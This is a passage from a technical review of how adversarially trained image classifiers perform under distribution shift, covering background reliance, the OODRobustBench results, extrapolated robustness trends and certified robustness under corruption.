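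The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the expected background. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this training set and compared accuracy on expected and unexpected backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks. On both datasets, the gap generally grew with the radius.

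They also added noise separately to objects and backgrounds to see which mattered more. As the radius grew, L2 training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background, both on a ten-class dataset and on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. L-infinity training had this effect only on the ten-class dataset. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds act as a smaller-scale feature when there are 1,000 classes, because a slight change can make the background fit another class. This would agree with the linear model, though they did not measure the scales directly.

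Another experiment supports the idea that spurious features can be hard to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green depending on the class and trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as tint and class were linked in the same way in the test images.

L2 training therefore seems worse than L-infinity training for backgrounds, although it was slightly better for corruptions. This pattern across norms is the best evidence for the theory. Comparisons with ordinary networks are less certain because those networks were more accurate, and less accurate networks might depend more on backgrounds however they were trained. In the ImageNet-9 example, the L2 ResNet-50 had a standard accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one.

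The same problem affects the results on ObjectNet. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy there than ordinary ones, whereas on ImageNet-C the share was roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to ObjectNet's unfamiliar backgrounds. But less accurate ordinary networks also keep a smaller share under natural shifts. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) found that ResNet-34 kept an average of 42.3% of its accuracy across several natural shifts, while the less accurate AlexNet kept 32.4%. The correlation of −0.19 between resistance to attack and effective robustness on ObjectNet does account for standard accuracy, and it suggests at most a slight harm.

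Lower standard accuracy need not be a disadvantage when a shift breaks a misleading link, such as one between an object and its background. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined six datasets, including Waterbirds, and on five of them found cases where higher standard accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. A method that lowered standard accuracy by ignoring the background could therefore do better on the shifted images. L2 adversarial training, however, appears to lower standard accuracy while making models rely more on the background.

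### The case for better accuracy on new domains

Theory does guarantee a benefit for very small shifts. Suppose that a shift changes every image x into an image x′ no more than ε away and leaves its label y alone. Then

E[ L(θ, x′, y) ] ≤ E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

because x′ is one of the images the attacker could have chosen. Lowering the adversarial loss on the right therefore lowers a ceiling on the loss after any such shift. Distributionally robust optimisation extends this idea by minimising the worst average loss over all data distributions close to the training one.

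The natural shifts discussed here and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are usually much larger than that, so the inequality cannot explain the gains on corrupted images.

The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) concludes that well-tuned adversarial training can improve robustness to a wide range of shifts. The results for corruptions and AdvProp's results on ImageNet-R support this, but there is much less evidence that it holds for photographs of new scenes.

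Transfer learning provides a different kind of support. According to Moayeri and colleagues, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that features from adversarially trained ImageNet networks gave better accuracy on new tasks than features from ordinary networks, even though the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

This is compatible with poor results under natural shifts. In transfer learning, the network trains further on labelled images from the new task, so it can learn which of its features are useful there, and the test images come from the same source as those labelled images. Under an unseen shift, the network has no new labels and has to combine its features as it learned to on the old images. Even if the features are useful, that combination can fail when the background changes.

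The Waterbirds results show how much the new labels matter. Moayeri and colleagues adapted networks released by Salman and colleagues to a new task by training a new last layer. The background matched the bird in 95% of the new images, so the new layer could learn to use the background, and the adversarially trained networks did worse on images where the two didn't match. Moayeri and colleagues cite work showing that retraining ordinary networks on images without this misleading link greatly reduced their reliance on it. Adversarially trained features may therefore be worth trying when representative labelled images from the new domain are available, but these findings are not a reason to expect better accuracy without such images.

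### Larger networks and more training data

Larger networks lose less standard accuracy to adversarial training. In the tests of Moayeri and colleagues, training with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 27.7 points for a ResNet-18, 21.3 for a ResNet-50 and 16.2 for a Wide ResNet-50. An L2 radius of 0.25 lowered it by only 2.4, 1.7 and 0.8 points. But even the largest network relied more on backgrounds after adversarial training. On ImageNet-9, the Wide ResNet-50 trained with an L2 radius of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the same network with standard training.

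More varied training data has helped more consistently with natural shifts. It was the only approach Taori and colleagues tested that improved effective robustness on several of these shifts, though by no more than about two points on ImageNetV2. A larger dataset alone was not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2.

The gains were much larger for vision-language models, which learn to match images with their captions. Feuer and colleagues compared how much of their ImageNet accuracy different models kept under natural shifts and under artificial ones such as blur and noise:

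| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Share kept, natural shifts | Share kept, artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC (vision-language) | 6.6 billion | 85.7% | 97.3% | not reported |
| ALIGN (vision-language) | 1.8 billion | 76.4% | 98.2% | not reported |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (vision-language) | 400 million | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (images only) | 300 million | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
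| ResNet-34 | 1.3 million | 73.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with noise | 1.3 million | 44.3% | 38.8% | 64.7% |

CLIP kept nearly all its accuracy under natural shifts and about two thirds under artificial ones. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept almost as large a share as CLIP under artificial shifts, but a much smaller share under natural ones. Vision-language pretraining can therefore make models robust to natural shifts, which adversarial training has mostly failed to do.

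Some of this advantage may come from training images that resemble the test images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures cut one network's error rate on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has many drawings and other renditions, which ImageNet's creators tried to exclude. A test set of renditions may not be much of a shift for a model trained on images from across the web.

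The comparison also doesn't show how adversarial training would affect a model like CLIP. It might make the model more robust to corruptions, where CLIP has more to gain, or it might weaken the robustness to natural shifts that CLIP gained from pretraining. The only adversarially trained network in the table is a ResNet-50 with no extra data, so its results are weak evidence for either possibility.

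## Does resistance to attack survive the shift, and can it be predicted?

Adversarially trained classifiers keep some of their resistance to attack on shifted images. When an attacker perturbs these images instead of the original test images, robust accuracy falls by an average of 18 to 20 points for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 27 points for ImageNet classifiers. The ranking of the classifiers changes little, so robust accuracy on the original test set predicts robust accuracy well under most shifts. Accuracy on unattacked shifted images is a poor predictor, because a network trained for corruptions can classify corrupted images very well and still have almost no resistance to attack.

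### Attacks on shifted images

In 2021, Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack at the usual perturbation radii to attack the RobustBench models on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. They reported that robustness is "maintained" under these shifts and correlates strongly with robustness on CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues tested far more models and shifts for OODRobustBench and described a severe loss of robustness. They attacked each model on 79 shifted test sets and combined the results as they had the accuracies discussed earlier, giving corruptions and natural images equal weight. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times as fast. The two attacks' results differed by only 0.16 points on average on the original test sets.

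| Models | Average loss of robust accuracy | Best model, original images | Best model, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 18 points | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 points | 85.0% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 27 points | 59.8% | 23.6% |

(The introduction to the same paper gives average losses of 18, 31 and 24 points, apparently because those figures also include unfamiliar types of attack on unshifted images.)

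The two studies agree on how the models rank and differ mainly in what they compare robust accuracy with. Robustness is maintained in that it stays far above the ordinary network's zero, but it is much lower than on the original images. The studies also overlap, because Li and colleagues took 85 of their CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. When they ran AutoAttack itself on five of the L-infinity models, with corruptions at the middle severity, robust accuracy fell from 43.2–56.3% to 24.8–34.7%. Each model lost 18 to 22 points, and their order stayed the same.

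On ImageNet, five models that scored between 25.3% and 48.1% under AutoAttack fell to between 7.2% and 17.5% after the shift. Their ranking stayed the same, except that the two weakest models, which were one percentage point apart, swapped places.

The loss varies greatly between shifts. CIFAR-10 L-infinity models lose an average of 38 points on artistic renditions, 32 on low contrast and 30 on fog, but only 8 to 12 on the three kinds of noise. Adversarially trained networks have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses on corrupted images when there is no attack.

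Li and colleagues also observe that robust accuracy falls most in the most robust models. The best L-infinity model loses 26 points, while the weakest in their main table loses 18. However, the best model keeps 63% of its original robust accuracy and the weakest keeps 58%. Models that are more robust on the original images are therefore still more robust on the shifted ones, by about 0.7 points for every point gained on the originals.

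### Lost accuracy and easier attacks

Robust accuracy can fall because the classifier already mislabels more of the shifted images, or because the attack succeeds more often on the images it labels correctly. The published averages allow a rough separation. For each of the three best models, the table gives the share of correctly labelled images on which the attack succeeds:

| Best model | Standard accuracy, original | Standard accuracy, shifted | Attack success, original | Attack success, shifted |
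|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 93.2% | 76.0% | 24% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 95.5% | 80.0% | 11% | 24% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 78.9% | 45.8% | 24% | 49% |

If the attack on the L-infinity CIFAR-10 model had succeeded only as often as it did on the original test images, robust accuracy on the shifted images would have been 57.7%. Lower accuracy before any attack therefore accounts for 13 of the 26 points lost, and the attack's higher success rate accounts for the other 13. Even the shifted images that the model still classifies correctly tend to need a smaller change to be misclassified than the original test images do.

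### How well the original test predicts the shifted one

For each shift, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line relating standard accuracy on the original images to standard accuracy on the shifted ones, and another for robust accuracy. Under most shifts, both lines had an R² above 0.9, and the fit was usually closer for robust accuracy. The fit was weaker for noise, fog, contrast, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A.

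The OODRobustBench website argues that the earlier RobustBench result was too narrow to establish such a trend. That result was based on three shifts and 39 models, all variants of one architecture family.

Their collection is less varied than its size suggests, because they trained 519 of the 706 models themselves, using 20 architectures but only four closely related training methods. Some correlations weakened when they left out the poorer models, because most of those were their own and the remaining published models use many different training methods. A close trend among similarly trained models is therefore weaker evidence about a new training method than about another network trained in a familiar way.

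### Why accuracy on noise is more predictable for robust models

Ordinary and adversarially trained models differ most in how well standard accuracy predicts accuracy on noisy images without an attack. For Gaussian and shot noise, Li and colleagues report an R² near 0 among ordinary models and about 0.8 among robust ones. They suggest that noise lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks by very different amounts, even when their standard accuracy is similar. Adversarial training makes all of them fairly resistant to noise, so the remaining differences follow standard accuracy more closely.

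R² depends on how much of the variation follows the trend:

R² = V_trend / (V_trend + V_rest)

Suppose differences in standard accuracy account for a standard deviation of 5 points in the models' accuracy on noisy images, and unrelated differences account for a standard deviation of 15 points. R² is then 25/(25 + 225), or 0.1. If adversarial training cuts the unrelated standard deviation to 2.5 points, R² rises to 25/(25 + 6.25), or 0.8, even though standard accuracy still accounts for the same 5 points.

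The comparison mixes two ways of fitting lines. Li and colleagues fitted lines to raw percentages for the robust models, but copied the values for ordinary models from Miller and colleagues, who fitted theirs on the probit scale. The probit scale usually makes such trends straighter, so this difference probably doesn't explain why the lines fit the robust models better. The two sets of models also differ, since Miller and colleagues included much older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours.

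The figure near 0 may also exaggerate the contrast. Miller and colleagues' Gaussian noise experiment, described earlier, gave an R² of 0.44. They also found that the trend for every corruption was more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so the poor fit for ordinary models is partly specific to CIFAR-10.

### Why robust accuracy might follow a line

Robust accuracy would not obviously follow a trend. Miller and colleagues warn that the usual trend can break down when an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift. In these tests, however, the adversary attacks both the original and the shifted images, so much of its effect appears in both scores.

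Their two-class model can be extended to show this. As before, the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by a and the random variation around them by c. An L2 attacker with radius ε can move every image by ε towards the boundary of a linear classifier. The accuracy under attack is then Φ((θ·μ − ε)/σ) on the original images, and the two robust accuracies satisfy approximately

Φ⁻¹(rob₂) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(rob₁) − (1 − a)ε/(cσ)

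The slope is the same as for accuracy without an attack. The last term lowers the line whenever a is below 1, because the shift has brought the classes closer together without changing the attacker's radius.

For example, a classifier with θ·μ = 2σ facing an attacker with ε = σ has a standard accuracy of 97.7% and a robust accuracy of 84.1%. If the shift reduces the distance between the classes by a fifth and changes nothing else, standard accuracy falls by about 3 points to 94.5%, but robust accuracy falls by more than 11 points to 72.6%. Low contrast should have a similar effect, which may be one reason robust accuracy falls so far on fog and contrast corruptions.

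One important oversimplification in the model is that any two classifiers with the same standard accuracy also have the same robust accuracy. This is plainly untrue of neural networks.

### Does standard accuracy predict robust accuracy under shift?

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between standard accuracy on the original images and robust accuracy on the shifted ones, or between robust accuracy on the original images and standard accuracy on the shifted ones. On ImageNet, they found a weak correlation. In the RobustBench collection, however, models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher standard accuracy under shift.

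The choice of models probably explains the disagreement. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to networks with high standard accuracy and poor robustness. Some of their own training recipes produced many such networks. For each architecture, they trained six of their 15 L-infinity networks with a version of TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that weighs robustness against standard accuracy. They chose low values, which favour standard accuracy.

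Their main table, which lists 20 published L-infinity models including the ten most robust, supports this explanation. Across these models, R² is about 0.77 between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and standard accuracy under shift, and about 0.73 between standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy under shift. The 20 models are not a random sample, but they show that these correlations are strong among the kind of models RobustBench collects.

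Extra training data helps to produce this correlation. Li and colleagues compared three networks that differ only in their training data. All are WideResNet-70-16s trained for L-infinity robustness:

| Extra data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.2% | 67.0% | 35.9% |
| Synthetic images | 88.7% | 66.2% | 70.7% | 42.8% |
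| Real images | 91.1% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 42.6% |

Adding either kind of data raises all four scores, but increasing the training radius usually raises robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy. A collection of models that differ mainly in data and size will therefore show a positive correlation, while a collection that differs mainly in radius, or in a setting like that of TRADES, may show no correlation or a negative one. Neither result is much help in predicting how a single change in training will affect a given network.

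Standard accuracy under shift can also rise without a rise in robust accuracy, even when the recipe is the same. In the last two rows, real images gave 2.5 points more standard accuracy under shift than synthetic ones, but robust accuracy was no higher.

### Models trained for corruptions

The separation is extreme in models built to handle corruptions. Li and colleagues attacked two models from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard, using an L-infinity radius of 8/255. One was CARD-Deck, the ensemble of networks with most of their connections removed, which is one of the two leading entries. The other was the ResNet-18 that combines AugMix with RLAT.

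| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy, shifted | Robust accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 94.7% | 0.1% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Best L-infinity model | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% | 44.4% |

CARD-Deck's accuracy on the shifted images is 7.5 points higher than that of the best L-infinity model, but an attacker can change its answer on nearly all of them. RLAT uses adversarial perturbations much smaller than the ones in this test, so its network may still resist weaker attacks. Good accuracy under shift evidently does not indicate resistance to attacks at the usual radius.

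Combining the two aims has not worked well so far. One method trains against several types of attack and treats each type as a separate domain, so that the network learns to perform about equally well on all of them. A ResNet-18 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 43.3% on the original images and 26.2% on the shifted ones, compared with 49.4% and 30.2% for plain PGD training. Li and colleagues still consider the combination promising and suggest treating groups of images as the domains instead.

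### Extrapolating to perfect robustness

If the straight-line trend continues, better robustness on CIFAR-10 alone will not be enough. A network trained with TRADES has a robust accuracy of 52.6% on the original images and 31.6% on the shifted ones. For the best model, the figures are 70.7% and 44.4%. The slope between them is

(44.4 − 31.6) / (70.7 − 52.6) = 0.71

and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would score

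44.4 + 0.71 × (100 − 70.7) = 65.1%

on the shifted images. Li and colleagues get 66% from their full set of L-infinity models, 71% for L2 models and 43% for ImageNet. The ceilings for individual shifts range from almost zero to 100%. For fog on ImageNet the slope is only about 0.1, so ten points of robust accuracy on the original images add about one point on foggy ones.

These ceilings depend heavily on the assumption that the line stays straight. On the probit scale, any line with a positive slope that passes through the same two models reaches 100% when the original score does. The next table compares the two extrapolations:

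| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Shifted images, straight line | Shifted images, probit line |
|---|---|---|
| 43.3% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| 60% | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| 73.7% | 46.5% | 46.9% |
| 80% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| 90% | 58.0% | 64.8% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 86.8% |
| 100% | 65.1% | 100% |

Up to about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the two lines are almost the same. The weakest model in the main table has a robust accuracy of 43.3% on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on the shifted images is 25.3%, which lies between the two predictions. For a model at 73.7%, the current best score on RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboard, both lines predict about 47% on the shifted images. The lines differ substantially only at levels of robustness that no model has reached, so the existing data can hardly show which is right.

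For accuracy without an attack, a curve fits better than a straight line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared three scales for the trend from CIFAR-10 to its re-collected test set. R² was 0.981 for raw accuracies, 0.996 on the probit scale and 0.998 on the logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale but uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The scales ranked in the same order on ImageNet.

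There is also a theoretical reason to expect a curve. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes a model in which each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation v, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), the classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (s − m) / √(1 + v²) )

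The probit of a classifier's accuracy on a test set is a linear function of its skill, s. The probits of its accuracy on two test sets are therefore linearly related, and a sufficiently skilled classifier can approach 100% on both. The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy if s measures skill at classifying images under attack.

A real ceiling below 100% is still likely for some shifts. Wrong labels impose one on any test set. A severe corruption can remove so much of an image's content that no classifier could recognise it. With low contrast, an object may differ from its background by no more than the attacker's radius, as in the earlier example. The attacker can then erase the visible difference between them, so neither a classifier nor a person could be robust to every change of this size.

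The 66% figure is therefore best read as a warning about the present trend, not as proof of a limit on what a robust classifier could achieve.

### Departures from the trend

Some models lose much more robust accuracy than the trend predicts, particularly on noise. The worst case Li and colleagues found was a WideResNet-28-10 trained with HAT, a method meant to improve the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. It lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, compared with average losses of 9, 12 and 8. Its robust accuracy fell from 60.9% on the original images to about 15% under Gaussian noise.

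HAT itself may not be the cause, since none of the three other HAT-trained models in RobustBench fails in this way, including one that also used synthetic images. Networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, a related augmentation method, did consistently fail in similar ways. Li and colleagues suspect that an image operation used by both methods is responsible, but they have not identified it. A recipe for training vision transformers, a different kind of network, also caused unusually large losses under Gaussian and shot noise.

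The HAT model's extra losses on noisy images lower its overall result by only about three points, because noise makes up three of the 15 corruptions and corruptions make up half the score. A user who relied on the trend and the average would not know that attacks succeed on most noisy images.

Averaging over severities can hide sudden failures too. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten increasing levels of Gaussian noise to MNIST digits and trained small networks on clean and very slightly noisy images. With ordinary training, the best networks at the fourth level labelled 77.8% of the digits correctly, but only 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. Networks that did best under mild noise often did worse than others under strong noise. The experiment measured accuracy without attacks, so robust accuracy would be no higher.

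Departures in the other direction, above the trend, are small. Li and colleagues calculated effective robustness from robust accuracy instead of standard accuracy, as a model's distance from a trend fitted to robust models. Extra data raised effective robustness by about 0.4 points for the WideResNet-70-16. On ImageNet, one kind of vision transformer reached +1.5 points, compared with −1.3 for a ResNet-152. The transformer's robust accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the ResNet's on the original images and 3.9 points higher on shifted images.

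A positive value does not always mean a better model. A network trained with variation regularisation, which penalises it for responding differently to different perturbations of the same image, reached +1.5 points. Its robust accuracy on shifted images was 31.8%, almost the same as the 31.6% of a network trained with PGD, but its standard accuracy on the original images was much lower, at 72.7% compared with 86.5%.

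### Prediction without labels

Fitting a trend normally requires labels for the shifted images. For accuracy without attacks, an existing method avoids this by using agreement, the share of images to which two models assign the same class. If agreement on the shifted images follows a line when plotted against agreement on the original images, that line can replace the one that relates the models' accuracies.

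Li and colleagues found that the agreement between robust models on attacked images is also close to linear, with an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise. This suggests that one could estimate robust accuracy from unlabelled images, for example before using a classifier in a new place. But an attack normally uses the correct label to calculate the loss. On unlabelled images it would have to use the classifier's own prediction, which is wrong more often under shift.

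### Certified robustness under shift

Certified methods guarantee a minimum level of robustness. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested whether such guarantees survive corruption.

They used randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change shorter than

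r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

in L2 norm can alter the answer. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. If a corruption changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the answer stays the same but the radius shrinks to 0.13. A guarantee can thus lose most of its value before accuracy falls at all.

Sun and colleagues averaged the certified radius over all test images, counting it as zero for images that the classifier mislabelled. They divided the corruptions into three groups by frequency. The table gives results for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, the basic training method for smoothing:

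| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.256 |
| High-frequency (noise, pixelation, JPEG) | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle (blurs, elastic distortion) | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency (brightness, fog, frost, snow, contrast) | 0.301 | 0.155 |

The average radius falls by 21% on CIFAR-10-C and 57% on ImageNet-C, and by 35% and 74% on their low-frequency groups. These larger drops match the weakness of noise-trained networks on fog and contrast described earlier. Two more-advanced training methods, one of which adds adversarial training, gave larger radii on the original CIFAR-10 images, but these radii also shrank sharply at low frequencies.

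A certified radius is a lower bound on robustness and can be loose, so a smaller radius does not prove that attacks have become easier by the same amount. Losing the guarantee is still a practical problem for anyone who chose the method to have one.

Better training can recover part of the loss. Sun and colleagues proposed FourierMix, which randomly changes the strength and alignment of an image's waves at all frequencies and blends the altered copies. Combining it with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on noisy and altered versions of the same image raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.460. A simpler consistency penalty without FourierMix raised it to 0.439, so most of the improvement seems to come from consistency. FourierMix helped more at low frequencies, where the full method reached 0.384 and the simpler one 0.346.

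Sun and colleagues also found that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Adding AutoAugment to noise training raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372, but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second, visually different set of corruptions. They suggest that AutoAugment's operations overlap too much with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

### Pretrained models

The trends in robust accuracy come mainly from models trained on one dataset, but many current classifiers start from a network pretrained on other images. Pretraining sometimes changes the trend for accuracy without attacks. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further (fine-tuned) on CIFAR-10 followed the same trend as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife-camera photographs, fine-tuned networks followed a different trend, which also seemed to depend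 on how strongly training penalised large weights.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats resistance to attack and performance under shift as separate goals of fine-tuning. It considers PGD attacks alongside shifts that change an object's background or style but not the object itself. Studying both outcomes matters because a fine-tuned model could stay on the accuracy trend and still lose its resistance to attack. CARD-Deck shows that the two outcomes can differ widely, and the lines fitted to adversarially trained models give no reason to assume that pretraining will prevent this.
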